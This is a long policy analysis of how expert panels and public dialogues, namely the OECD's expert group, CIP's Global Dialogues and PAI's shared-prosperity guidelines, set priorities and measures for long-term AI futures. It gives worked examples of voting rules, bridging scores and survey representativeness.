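| Preparing workers for disruption | Job displacement | Perhaps better jobs, if retraining leads to them |
| Empowering civil society | Weak public oversight | More powerful citizens and civil society |
| Preventing excessive concentration of power | Dominance by a few companies and countries | Partly less inequality, through technology available to all |
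| Policies aimed at specific benefits | Too little use of AI for public purposes | Healthcare and climate, among others |

Six of the ten policies only reduce a risk. Disclosure does not serve the benefit of transparent institutions, because the policy would make AI developers reveal how they built and tested their models, while the benefit involves governments using AI to find inefficiencies in their own data. Preparing workers is also an odd case, because job displacement is not one of the ten risks.

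The last policy has to cover nearly all the benefits. It doesn't specify what a minister should do if she wants AI to speed up drug discovery, for example. The report gives much more guidance on preventing harm, including separate priorities for liability, disclosure and risk management.

Benefits and risks partly overlap. A hospital may refuse to buy an AI diagnostic system until it knows who would pay for a wrong diagnosis, in which case liability rules would help patients benefit from AI. Governments may also be right to focus on risks, since companies can usually earn money by providing benefits but have less reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers.

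Members gave risks somewhat higher importance than benefits in the early results, but the survey may have contributed to this imbalance. Some members suspected that people favour concepts they already know, such as AI safety, and suggested that the OECD write a few visions of the future to help members think beyond the familiar. The staff replied that later work would make more use of scenarios, but by then members had already begun scoring the items.

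### How the rule can decide the winner

A panel's choice can depend heavily on the rule for combining opinions. In an invented example, ten experts have to choose between liability rules (A), safety research (B) and retraining (C). Six rank them A, B, C, and the other four rank them B, C, A.

If the panel counts only first choices, liability rules win by 6 to 4. The Borda count instead gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. Liability rules receive 12 points from the six experts who put them first and none from the other four. Safety research receives 6 points from those six and 8 from the other four, and wins by 14 to 12.

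Five more experts join, all with the same opinions as the original six. No one has changed their mind, but liability rules now win under both methods.

| Panel | First choices | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 experts | A 6, B 4, C 0 | A 12, B 14, C 4 |
| 15 experts | A 11, B 4, C 0 | A 22, B 19, C 4 |

Counting first choices ignores that four of the original ten experts consider liability rules the worst option. The Borda count includes this information, which makes it attractive to a panel seeking an option most people can accept. However, its result depends on retraining being on the list, even though nobody ranks retraining first. If the organisers removed retraining, the original ten experts would prefer liability rules to safety research by 6 to 4 under either method. The wage subsidies had a similar effect in the invented test of no-regrets actions.

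The OECD asked for scores, which also show how strongly people feel. Suppose the six experts give liability rules 8 and safety research 7, and the four give them 2 and 9. Safety research has the higher average, 7.8 to 5.6. But if the six guess how the others will score, they can exaggerate by giving liability rules 10 and safety research 2. Liability rules then win by 6.8 to 4.8. The OECD describes a 10 as the most important issue of all, which gives members some reason not to exaggerate but cannot prevent it.

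The OECD group's membership also changed by more than the example requires, growing from 54 to more than 65 in its first year. Staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft attended in July 2023, but none of the four companies appears on the list for September, when members discussed the early results. Those members may still have answered the survey, and there is no evidence that their presence would have changed the top tens, but readers cannot rule out that possibility without a breakdown of the scores by sector.

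### What a list of ten leaves out

A list can make a disputed item look the same as one that everybody moderately supports. A policy that every member scores 7 has the same average as one that half the members score 10 and the other half score 4, but a government that adopted the second policy would face much more opposition. The OECD calculated the variance of each item's scores for this reason, but the blog post gives neither averages nor variances.

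At their first meeting, members agreed not to force a consensus. In September, some recommended the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a controversy until they agree on a fair description of their disagreement. Others wanted to keep the points of consensus general, because details tend to divide people. General wording can help hold a group together, but members may then agree on little more than an item's title. For instance, the blog post's entry on economic growth covers estimates from a 1–7% rise in world output by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over decades, so two members could both rate growth highly while imagining very different economies.

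Scoring items separately also obscures how they depend on one another. The OECD notes that opaque systems can make many other risks worse, so a policy that reduced opacity might be worth more than its own score suggests. Safety research might be worth much less if companies are racing too fast to apply the results. Inequality appears on both lists, because AI could reduce it or worsen it. A government therefore cannot just add up the scores, or assume that the three highest-scoring policies would make the best set of three.

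A top-ten list can also include two conflicting aims without anyone having to choose between them, so it doesn't show what governments would have to give up. Members broadly agreed on controlling dangerous models and on preventing concentrations of power, but strict licences could help control dangerous models while making power more concentrated. Members disagreed about open-source models, a possible alternative. Some valued them as a check on companies that keep their models to themselves, and others feared misuse and accidents if powerful models had too few controls.

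At the first meeting, one member asked for a clear framework for such trade-offs. The organisers could have given each member 100 points to divide among the policies. This would have made members set priorities, because someone who rates both licensing and support for small developers at 8 out of 10 could not give each of them 80 points.

### The case for a list governments can accept

The OECD's report needed approval from the governments' working party, so it could hardly recommend a detailed policy that many governments opposed. Delegates can agree that liability rules should be clearer while still disagreeing about whether developers or users should pay. A minister can then cite the list at home as more than the opinion of one company or campaign group, and a country with few AI specialists gets a reasonable place to start. Participants in the 2022 workshop made a similar case for building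 consensus, and said it had already produced the OECD AI Principles.

Some subjects are hard for the OECD's expert group to include, however much they worry its members. In June 2024 a member said the group had paid too little attention to national security. The staff replied that defence lies outside the OECD's remit, which limits what it can recommend.

At the same meeting, the co-chairs proposed using formal reports for subjects on which the full support of member countries adds the most value, and blog posts or working papers for less settled ideas. They also proposed examining disagreements so that policymakers could understand each side. In November 2024, according to the OECD (2025), one expert suggested publishing the distribution of members' answers instead of relying on consensus. The OECD could do this and still keep its top-ten lists by adding the spread of scores for each item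 and the items that narrowly missed the cut. Some public dialogues use a bridging score, which favours statements with support across opposing groups. This score would also be useful to readers only if it were published with the list.

### After the merger

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), another intergovernmental initiative, joined forces with the OECD's work on AI in 2024. The group first met after the change on 14 November, the day the OECD published the report. By then, scenarios the group had discussed had been a key input to an OECD Global Strategy Group meeting on AI governance. This is some evidence that the OECD used the group's work, but not that any government acted on the lists.

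*GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (DeMello, 2024) reports that participants at the November meeting were notably divided over the risks of AGI. Some worried about loss of human control, but most were reluctant to make this a near-term priority. The OECD's official summary of the meeting does not mention AGI. DeMello edits the website of a company whose founder took part, so this is one participant's impression at second hand. It is still plausible, because the OECD had recorded similar disagreements in July 2023 and June 2024.

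Members also heard the first results of a separate survey on thresholds, meaning the levels of risk or capability at which stricter rules would apply to an AI system. The OECD reported that 166 members of its wider expert network answered the survey and 45 people contributed to a public consultation. They agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but disagreed about what should happen when a system crosses one.

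GPAI's Tokyo centre proposed projects for 2025 on AI agents, on red lines in high-risk industries and on making AI safe by design. Members were interested, but broadly agreed to concentrate on scenarios, which they saw as the group's particular strength. At a meeting in March 2025, the co-chairs outlined four levels of AI capability for 2035, from a plateau to transformative advances, and planned to assess how likely each was (OECD, 2025). Several experts objected that the levels left out politics, economics and how widely people would use AI. Others thought the scenarios could be rigorous only if they covered fewer variables. Members also wanted earlier dates, because AI might advance very quickly.

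The OECD's February 2026 paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper uses evidence up to October 2025, so in the first scenario AI stays at roughly its level that autumn. The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios because the evidence could not rule out any of them and the experts consulted had little confidence in their own predictions.

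Six OECD staff members wrote the paper with comments from the expert group, and it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries. It covers what AI may be able to do by 2030 but does not update the ranking of benefits, risks and policies, which is still based on a survey that began in August 2023. In September 2023, members suggested that the OECD repeat the survey later to see who had changed their mind. A new version could also collect separate scores for scenarios of slow and fast AI progress, which would be as useful here as at PAI's workshop.

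## How public dialogues find areas of agreement

The OECD's experts scored a list that staff had drawn up. In CIP's Global Dialogues, members of the public answer many questions in their own words and then vote on one another's answers. Organisers can therefore discover reasons they hadn't thought of and still estimate how many people share them.

### From a question to a published dataset

CIP first chooses a topic and writes the questions. It repeats some of them in every round to track changes over time, and takes others from outside organisations, which it helps to word them. According to Banks, CIP uses both automated translation and human adaptation to suit the questions to each of seven languages. Before the first launch, 20 people tried out the questions.

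Prolific then recruits about 1,000 people to fill the regional quotas. Its staff watch how many people in each group finish, advertise again where numbers are low, and redistribute unfilled places. Participants connect to Remesh, a platform for large text conversations. They answer closed questions by choosing from a list and open questions in their own words. Remesh translates the written answers, and participants vote on some of other people's answers.

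Nobody could read 1,000 answers in half an hour, so participants vote on only some of them. In a similar process with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, the votes covered only a small fraction of the possible pairs of participants and statements, according to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) explains that Remesh fills the gaps with machine-learning models, which predict whether each participant would agree with every other answer. If a woman agrees with four statements about finding meaning in work, a model may predict that she would agree with a fifth. When CIP reports that 60% of people agreed with a written answer, the figure therefore probably includes predictions as well as votes. That makes it less reliable than the result of a closed question, which participants answered directly.

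The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) usually has preliminary results one to two weeks after it starts designing the questions. It later publishes the data, so outsiders can recount the answers and check CIP's summary. CIP's *Global Dialogues Challenge* attracted more than 500 people from 30 countries, who used the data to make games, films, poems and research papers.

The table shows the size of each round. The first seven rows come from Hadfield and Konya's *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026), and the last comes from *Built on Shared Knowledge* by the Collective Intelligence Project, where Hadfield works.

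| Round | People | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,280 | About 60 |
| 2 | 1,105 | About 55 |
| 3 | 971 | 63 |
| 4 | 1,050 | 57 |
| 5 | 1,057 | About 60 |
| 6 | 1,037 | About 60 |
| 7 | 1,022 | 65 |
| 8 | 1,041 | 64 |

CIP's own figures do not always match those in the table. Its *2024 Annual Report* gives 1,200 people, 68 countries and eight languages for the first pilot, which appears to be round 1. A CIP web page lists only 904 people for round 8, perhaps because it leaves out people with incomplete demographic information. For 2025, CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports more than 6,000 people in seven rounds, while its *Democracy and AI* reports over 10,000 in six. The first seven rounds in the table add up to 7,522 people, so the higher total looks wrong unless it includes other projects.

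### What people wanted in the first round

The 2024 pilot had forty questions about scenarios, values, outcomes and cultural preferences. More than 75% of participants preferred international coordination on AI to each country going its own way. More than 75% were also willing to give up significant benefits, including health advances and financial support, to prevent a single actor from dominating AI. One participant worried that a government with full control over AI would restrict people's freedom and suppress their voices.

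People disagreed more about culture. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that the Global North and the Global South differed by at least 15% on cultural preservation and pluralism. A participant who described their culture as collectivist feared that AI would make the world more individualistic.

The OECD's experts also favoured international cooperation and limits on concentrated power. However, CIP's annual report paraphrases the questions and does not specify exactly what people offered to give up. A man willing to give up "health advances" in general might refuse to give up a treatment for his daughter's diabetes. CIP found that scenarios were particularly effective at helping participants think through trade-offs. A scenario could specify which treatment would be delayed, by how many years, and what the dominant company or government might otherwise do.

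### How people would share the wealth from AI

CIP held the eighth round with the Windfall Trust. The table gives CIP's descriptions of the questions because its post does not include the questionnaire.

| Question, as CIP describes it | Most common answer | Other answers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Which society would you prefer if AI handled most tasks? | Guaranteed jobs, with shorter hours and better conditions: 52% | Guaranteed income, with work no longer central: 39% |
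| Why should people share AI's benefits? | AI is built on shared human knowledge: 46% | Compensation for lost jobs: 32%; payment for personal data used in training: 13% |
| What would you want for your community if AI automated many jobs? | Free public services: 57% | Direct cash: 10% |
| How should a global AI fund deliver resources? | Cash sent straight to people: 67% | Government grants or better public services: 9% |
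| Who should run a new fund? | A small expert team: 52% | Not reported |
| Who should run it once it is global? | A large representative council: 69% | Not reported |
| How should the fund choose the council? | Mainly for expertise: 48% | Elections: 34%; government appointment: 11% |
| Which regions should come first? | The poorest, even if AI did not cause their poverty: 64% | Not reported |

The first question resembles the dispute that divided the Forum's experts, but CIP counted how many people took each side. Jobs led in every region with a substantial sample, though only by 47.2% to 40.8% in North America. If a region supplied 100 participants, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 10 points on each figure, so a gap that small could be due to chance.

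The written answers suggest that the two sides have much in common. Supporters of guaranteed jobs mentioned identity, purpose and social contact. Many supporters of guaranteed income also valued meaningful activity, but wanted people to be able to do it without having to earn a living from it. Participants disagreed most sharply over whether a guaranteed income would make people lazy and corrupt. Only 10% of Buddhist participants agreed with one such statement, compared with 75% of participants in Indonesia.

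The answers about services and cash seem to conflict. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) suspects that people want public services but do not trust public institutions to provide them. Some of its other results support this explanation, since 56% of respondents distrusted their government to do what is right and 48.7% named corruption as a concern about an AI wealth fund. But the two questions also concern different organisations. Someone might want their local council to run a free clinic and still prefer cash from a distant global fund. CIP could test its explanation by asking people what the fund should provide if an institution they trusted ran the services.

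The reasons for sharing could affect who receives the money. A nurse who keeps her job has no claim if the purpose is to compensate people for lost jobs, but she does if the money is shared because everyone helped to create the knowledge behind AI. The shared-knowledge argument led overall, but compensation led in Europe, by 41% to 39%, and reached 50% in the Middle East and North Africa. A country could combine a payment to everyone with extra help for people who lose their jobs, if it could afford both.

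### Opinions about today's AI

Participants also described the AI they already use, but these descriptions are a poor guide to the future they want. In round 8, 72% said AI had noticeably or profoundly improved their daily lives, and 60% expected it to reduce the availability of good jobs over the next decade. Many of those who expected fewer good jobs presumably hope they are wrong.

Trust in current chatbots is also easy to misread, because someone can trust a chatbot to explain a medical form without wanting it to set the health budget. Banks reports that 58% of participants in the first three rounds trusted their AI chatbots, while 30% trusted their elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that people trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than their chatbots.

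Answers about AI and government also depend on how the question is worded. In 2025, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. In round 8, only 38% agreed that AI would make better decisions than elected governments about its own impact on their lives, and 28% disagreed. The different samples may explain some of the gap, but "could" is easier to accept than "would", and people may judge a local councillor differently from a national government. Only 28% of participants in 2025 agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

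### How a bridging score works

CIP says it uses "bridging-based" methods, among others, to find both majority opinions and minority concerns. The online tool Polis is an example of this approach. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. The software puts people who vote alike into the same opinion group. Participants do not have to declare a party or religion, so a Kenyan teacher and a Japanese engineer can end up in the same group.

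The organisers calculate a simple bridging score by multiplying the groups' agreement rates, so a statement needs support in every group to score well. Suppose 100 people fall into one group of 80 and another of 20, and vote on two statements.

| Statement | Agreement in the group of 80 | Agreement in the group of 20 | Overall agreement | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% (72 people) | 20% (4 people) | 76% | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 |
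| Y | 65% (52 people) | 65% (13 people) | 65% | 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 |

X might be "Governments should license all powerful AI models" and Y "Developers should publish their safety tests". X wins by 76 to 65 if the organisers choose the statement with the most supporters, but Y wins easily if they use the bridging score. A government that needs the smaller group's cooperation would probably find Y easier to carry out.

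The result depends on how the software divides people. If it treated all 100 as a single group, X would win by 0.76 to 0.65. The formula also matters. A statement with 90% support in one group and only 50% in the other would score 0.45 and narrowly beat Y. If the organisers instead ranked statements by their lowest agreement rate in any group, Y would win by 65% to 50%.

Polis also adjusts for small numbers of votes by adding one imaginary agreement and one imaginary non-agreement to each group's votes on a statement. If only one person in a group votes on a statement and agrees, the agreement rate is two-thirds instead of 100%, so a single vote can't make the whole group appear unanimous.

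Bridging can also give a small group something close to a veto. If 90 workers and 10 shareholders vote on a proposed tax on AI companies' profits, and 81 of the workers and one shareholder support it, the tax has 82% support but a bridging score of only 0.09. A proposal that half of each group supports would score 0.25. People who would lose money from a fair policy may therefore be able to keep it off the list. Organisers can reduce this danger by publishing overall support beside the bridging score, so readers can see which popular proposals failed to bridge the groups and who opposed them.

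Groups may agree about a danger and still disagree about what to do. RadicalxChange's *Can AI See Me?* (2026) describes an online event in July 2026 where 39 people deliberated on 84 statements about AI and human dignity. They agreed that AI can know people too well, which may make them dependent on it and weaken their relationships with one another, but they disagreed about the remedy.

### Learning before voting

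In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people by lottery and usually bring them together for several days. Members question specialists who disagree with one another, discuss the subject in small groups, and vote on recommendations they have often helped write. Participants in a deliberative poll also learn about a subject and discuss it, but they do not have to agree on recommendations. They answer the same questionnaire before and after, so organisers can measure how their opinions change.

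An assembly member considering a global wealth fund could ask who manages existing public funds, how large the payments are and what happens when the stock market falls. She could reconsider her first answer after hearing another member object to it.

The extra time costs money. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) estimates that an in-person deliberative poll costs $1–2 million and a global assembly more than $10 million, and says its first pilot was 10 to 100 times cheaper. CIP can therefore return to a subject every few months, whereas assembly organisers may be able to afford only one assembly.

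Some exercises fall between these two. Participedia describes a day of discussion in the We, the Internet dialogue in which participants watched a background video with contrasting views, talked in groups, and then filled in individual questionnaires. Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) held dialogues on generative AI with laypeople in Nigeria, Japan and Germany, and varied the groups by gender, age and knowledge of AI. Participants considered what a desirable future with such systems could look like and proposed measures to reach it. Discussions like these can produce more considered proposals than a short online session, but organisers need to question participants both before and after the discussion to find out whether anyone changed their mind.

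A coalition launched at the 2025 Paris AI summit planned to do this on a large scale. According to Democracy Without Borders, it intended to combine local dialogues with a global deliberative poll in 2025–26, and hoped to involve 10,000 people from more than 100 countries. Web searches found no results from this poll, and no before-and-after figures from any other assembly or deliberative poll on AI in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how CIP's results would change if participants had days to learn and discuss.

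Organisers would need to publish how many people changed their answers in each direction, as well as the totals. In an invented example, 200 people take part in a deliberative poll on the choice between guaranteed jobs and guaranteed income. At the start, 104 of them (52%) prefer jobs. During the poll, 30 people abandon that preference and 18 adopt it, which leaves 92 (46%). The total falls by only six percentage points, although 48 people have changed their answers.

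Some participants might have changed their answers without any discussion, perhaps because of a news story or because they had no firm opinion. The organisers therefore question a control group of 200 similar people who do not take part. If support for jobs falls by six points among participants and from 52% to 50% in the control group, the best estimate of the effect of deliberation is four points. With groups of this size, a four-point difference could easily be chance.

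CIP says its dialogues reveal people's considered judgements after they encounter trade-offs, disagreement and collective reasoning. It could test this with little extra effort by asking the same closed question before and after participants vote on one another's reasons. CIP also plans longitudinal panels, in which the same people answer again in later rounds. These would record changes over months, but without a control group it would be hard to tell whether the dialogues had caused them.

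### Who writes the question

Organisers can unintentionally influence answers by how they word the options. In round 8, CIP offered a choice between a society that guarantees jobs, "with shorter hours and better conditions", and one that guarantees an income, "where work is no longer central". If the questionnaire used similar words, the first option included two improvements that almost any worker would want, while the second did not promise a generous income. Some of the 52% who chose the first option may have wanted shorter hours more than guaranteed jobs.

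CIP could measure this effect by showing half the participants a version without the improvements, or one that set the income at a typical wage. If support for jobs stayed near 52%, the wording would matter little. If it fell to 40%, a minister should hesitate before citing the result against a basic income.

The question about why people should share AI's benefits also assumes that they should. Someone who thinks investors have earned most of the profits may have picked the least objectionable reason on the list. The three reported reasons account for 91% of the answers, and CIP does not say what the other 9% answered.

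A reader commenting on CIP's review of 2025 complained that CIP tightly controls the topics, the participants and how the sessions run, and proposed an unmoderated database where anyone could record any opinion. But such a database would have the same self-selection problem as an open call, and people could flood it with copies of the same view. CIP had not replied beneath the comment.

Elsewhere, CIP offers some protection against the way it frames questions. Questions from outside organisations may raise concerns that its staff would miss. People can also use the open answers to object to the options they are given. Some people who could not decide between jobs and income explained that they wanted purpose and belonging as well as security and freedom. Researchers can look for similar objections in the published data, including any that CIP left out of its summary.

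### Agreement on vague statements

Among the written answers CIP quoted from round 8, the one with the highest agreement, at 72%, favoured neither jobs nor income. The participant who wrote it found the choice difficult because people need both financial security and meaningful contribution. The quoted answers that favoured jobs or income had about 60% agreement. It is unclear from the post whether everyone voted on the undecided answer or only other undecided participants. Either way, the answer is easy to accept because agreeing with it does not require anyone to give up anything.

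Bridging scores may reward such statements, which raises the same problem as the general wording in the OECD's lists. For example, the 75% who supported international coordination in the first round may include people who want a treaty banning some systems and others who want countries to share their best models.

Organisers can check the final wording with participants. The peacebuilding project used bridging-based ranking and language models to help find and express common ground, then asked participants to vote on the resulting collective statements. This kind of check can catch a summary that distorts what people meant, but it will not necessarily make a vague statement more precise, since participants may like it because it is vague.

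The Collective Intelligence Project ran a separate exercise with about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives, and reports over 70% consensus across political groups on what counts as political bias in AI systems. The exercise produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for evaluating AI. The consensus suggests that organisers can seek agreement on specific questions as well as broad principles, although criteria for a chatbot's answers are easier to specify than a plan for the world economy.

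For a long-term vision, organisers could follow each popular statement with two or three more demanding versions. They could ask people who support cooperation whether they would still support it if their own country had to admit foreign inspectors, or if a useful model arrived two years later. A fall in support from 75% to 45% would be more useful to governments than the original figure because it would show which condition many supporters would not accept.

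### People who are not online

Round 8 excluded anyone without reliable internet access, and 67% of its participants were under 35. Hadfield and Konya propose an index to measure such imbalances. It adds up the gaps between each group's share of the sample and its share of the world's population, halves the total and subtracts it from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. The dialogues match the world's population very closely on gender (0.99) and fairly closely on continent (0.83).

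The Collective Intelligence Project gives a score of 0.63 for the balance between urban and rural people. The United Nations estimated in 2018 that about 55% of the world's people lived in urban areas. To score 0.63, a sample with too many urban people must be about 92% urban. The urban and rural shares are then each off by 37 points, and half the total gap, or 0.37, is subtracted from 1. In a sample of 1,000, about 80 people would live in rural areas instead of about 450.

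CIP could correct the total by giving each rural answer more weight. Each of the 80 rural people would then count about 5.6 times, so a few unusual answers could noticeably change the result. The weighted sample would be only about as precise as a random sample of 350 people. In a more detailed calculation that separates urban and rural people within each country, Hadfield and Konya find an average effective sample size of about 96. When they group people by country, gender and age, the average is 189.

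They also compare the dialogues with the World Values Survey, a large international survey that interviews tens of thousands of people in each wave. CIP's dialogues score higher on country, gender and age combined (0.34 to 0.20) because they cover more countries. But the World Values Survey has an effective sample of about 5,700 and scores higher on urban and rural balance (0.85 to 0.63) and on age alone (0.83 to 0.71). CIP's website presents the comparison as evidence that "deliberate design outperforms convenience sampling", although Hadfield and Konya say the World Values Survey uses probability sampling.

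Weighting cannot correct for the absence of people who have no way to enter the sample. The finding that 98% of participants encounter AI at least weekly is therefore weak evidence of how often those people encounter it.

CIP acknowledges these limits. It describes round 8 as a structured dialogue that can indicate regional patterns, not a nationally representative poll, and says that participants were disproportionately young, urban and digitally engaged. It publishes representativeness scores and plans to expand into more of the Global South. Elsewhere, though, it calls its participants "a representative sample of the globe", which its scores do not support.

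Recruiting online in more countries would improve the geographical balance but still miss people without internet access. A local partner could put a few of the same closed questions to 200 people in poorly connected villages, reading them aloud where necessary. If they chose guaranteed jobs at about the same rate as CIP's online participants, that result would be more trustworthy. If most of them wanted something that was not on the list, CIP would know which question to add to the next round.

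## How a vision becomes a definition, a set of principles and a measure

In CIP's eighth dialogue, 52% of participants preferred a society that guarantees jobs. A government acting on this would have to decide whether ten hours a week at the minimum wage counts as a job, whether a delivery rider without a contract has one, and how many people can be out of work before the guarantee has failed. Officials who settle these questions on their own have a lot of freedom to decide what the public wanted.

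An organisation's choice of measure depends on how it defines a good future. It can describe an end state, list several acceptable futures, set minimum conditions, or specify a fair process and leave the outcome open.

### End states, acceptable sets and minimum conditions

The winning entries in FLI's contest describe end states. The description of Meraki covers its government, its machines and its people's hobbies, so anyone could compare the real world with it in 2045. The main objection to such visions is that people have a poor record of designing ideal societies. *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to superintelligence, points out that writers since Plato have described supposed utopias that now look dystopian. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that locking in today's best guess could make some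 errors permanent before anyone can see them. This objection is strong if people try to build Meraki, but weak if they only discuss it.

The Forum's six visions are examples of acceptable futures. Russell and Susskind considered the lack of consensus on a target one of the greatest obstacles to action, and having several acceptable futures lets people start without agreeing on one. But six examples do not show which other futures would be acceptable. In one possible future, half the population has guaranteed jobs under constant surveillance and the other half lives on a basic income. Job guarantees and basic income both have some support in the Forum's report, yet many of its participants would presumably reject this combination. Excluding it would require a rule about surveillance, which would be a minimum condition.

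Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) sets a minimum condition that companies should always pay the people who label and check their training data more than the local living wage. People who disagree about the ideal society can often agree on a minimum like this, and an auditor can check whether a company meets it. The objection is that a society could meet every minimum condition and still be much worse than it might have been.

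*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) illustrates how much the quality of a surviving future could matter. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future, then making survival certain would add 2% of that best value in expectation (20% × 10%). Raising the quality of a surviving future from 10% to 100% would add 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much.

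The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If a safe and prosperous world would already be 90% as good as possible, the answer reverses, because guaranteeing survival would gain 18% and perfecting the future only 8%. MacAskill and a co-author defend the low figure in later essays. MacAskill also concedes that improving a surviving future is probably less tractable than preventing a catastrophe, and calls this the strongest argument against his view.

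### A good position to choose from

MacAskill thinks that people today have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like. He therefore proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. Similarly, a teenager who does not know what career she wants can still see that a good education will keep her options open. He and Toby Ord have promoted one version, the "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes time to debate what a good life is.

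Forethought also contrasts viatopia with what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, in which people solve the most urgent problems one at a time without an overall vision. It objects that the transition to superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and people would need a way to decide which to solve first. For example, they might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down so that people have time to become wiser and better at coordinating.

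The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. The essay suggests equivalents for whole societies, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. It adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction: many futures remain possible, people are able and motivated to reflect on their values, better arguments win out over time, and nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

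This list is provisional and does not yet set priorities. Faster AI development might bring abundance sooner but raise the risk of catastrophe. Abundance and avoiding catastrophe are both on the list, so a government would still need to know how much of one to give up for the other. The conditions can also conflict, because arrangements that nobody can overturn close off some futures.

The main objection to defining a good future by a fair process is that no process is neutral. Someone has to decide which arguments are better and whose reflection counts. The people in To Light who refuse the life-extending medicine might not want more technological capability. They could reasonably say that a society organised around acquiring it had already made an important choice for them.

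A multi-stakeholder body could still use the idea to examine its recommendations, asking which later choices each one would rule out and how long a future government would need to reverse it. A government could more easily sell a stake in an AI company than take back control of its benefits system after dismissing the staff who knew how to run it.

### How long is long-term?

The exercises look ahead to three main dates. PAI's two scenarios, the OECD's paper on AI trajectories, the Government Office for Science's five scenarios and the World Economic Forum's four futures for jobs stop at 2030. Foresight's pathways and the OECD group's four capability levels extend to 2035. FLI's contest and RAND's workshop used 2045.

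By most ordinary standards, 2030 is not long-term. All four exercises that use it produced their scenarios in 2026, so the scenarios cover about one term of a parliament. A child born in 2026 would start school in 2030 and leave in about 2045. A 20-year-old who started work in 2026 would retire at 65 in 2071, so even the most distant of the three dates covers less than half of a working life.

Short horizons have advantages. Analysts know more about 2030 than about later decades, and ministers may still be in office then to answer for what they did. Near-term events can also matter for the distant future. Forethought argues that people may make decisions during the transition that set humanity's course indefinitely.

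That argument justifies calling a 2030 exercise long-term only if it covers what would be hard to undo. A government can cut overly generous unemployment insurance in its next budget, but changing who owns most of the world's automated production could be much harder, especially if the owners had gained influence over the legislature.

When Partnership on AI asks companies to assess a particular AI system, it uses a different kind of horizon: how long the company expects the system to remain in use. This is practical, but the effects may last longer than the software. A town could need thirty years to recover from job losses caused by software that the company replaced after three. PAI itself cites research suggesting that the disappearance of stable, well-paid jobs can reshape a region, with more addiction and more "deaths of despair".

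### Shared prosperity, step by step

PAI's Guidelines show how much a vision can change on the way to a measure. The table follows one path through them.

| Stage | Content | What this step leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | AI widely enriches humanity and gives people the time, resources and tools to pursue the goals that matter most to them | |
| Principle | AI should improve the availability and quality of formal jobs across skill, demographic and geographic groups | Income and free time that do not come from a job |
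| Question | Will the system increase the share of an organisation's revenue that goes to workers and society? | Safety, autonomy and other matters that PAI covers in separate questions |
| Indicator | Spending on workers' wages and benefits, excluding top executives, divided by revenue | The actual level of pay, and benefits to people who do not work there |

The biggest change comes between the vision and the principle. PAI concentrates on jobs because most people in the world still get most of their income by selling their labour. It left basic income and other redistribution outside the scope of this version, while accepting that they might be important, especially in the longer term. But a society that paid everyone a generous basic income could fulfil the vision without meeting the principle. The Guidelines may therefore not measure progress towards the future wanted by the 39% of CIP's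 participants who preferred guaranteed income to guaranteed jobs.

PAI originally planned a stronger measure. In a talk published as GovAI's *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*, Klinova, who then led PAI's work on labour, described "shared prosperity targets", measurable commitments by the AI industry to increase the number of good jobs in the wider economy. Companies could adopt them voluntarily or with encouragement from regulators. The targets were modelled on carbon emissions targets, which companies can use even though nobody can predict exactly how one factory will affect the climate.

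It was hard to find a measure of AI's effect on labour that was as easy to count as carbon. Economists call a technology labour-saving if it reduces demand for labour across the whole economy, but nobody can observe that effect before the technology is in use. In *AI and Shared Prosperity*, Klinova and Korinek (2021) proposed comparing the demand for labour that a system displaces with the demand it creates, including demand from the extra wealth that higher productivity brings.

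Suppose a restaurant chain installs self-order kiosks and cuts 100 jobs. Its suppliers create 15. The chain also lowers its prices, and customers spend the savings elsewhere, which supports another 60 jobs. The net loss is 25 jobs. If the chain keeps the savings as profit, the 60 jobs may never appear, and the loss could be as high as 85. A kiosk manufacturer cannot easily predict which will happen, and it may not even know which countries will be affected. Klinova showed a picture of kiosks in South Africa, where unemployment was 29% even before the pandemic. Once companies had paid to develop the technology for the United States, they could deploy it cheaply in countries with much lower wages.

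In an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a PAI staff member says that robust methods for telling labour-saving from labour-complementing AI are scarce, and that PAI developed the Guidelines to help address this. Under the Guidelines' test, a system complements a group of workers if demand for their labour would rise when the system became cheaper to use, and substitutes for them if demand would fall. If the price of a legal drafting tool halved and law firms hired more paralegals as a result, the tool would complement paralegals. But a developer has to apply the test before any such price change, so in practice it has to guess how demand would respond.

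### What companies assess and what they have to judge

PAI's Guidelines ask developers and employers to check each AI system for ten signals of opportunity and eighteen signals of risk. The opportunities include creating new paid tasks and widening access to work. The risks include less predictable schedules, closer monitoring, and software that predicts the lowest wage a worker will accept. A company has to go through the whole list, record its reasons, and describe which groups would gain or lose. It then repeats the process for its suppliers' and customers' markets. PAI also wants companies to involve the affected workers and to pay outside contributors.

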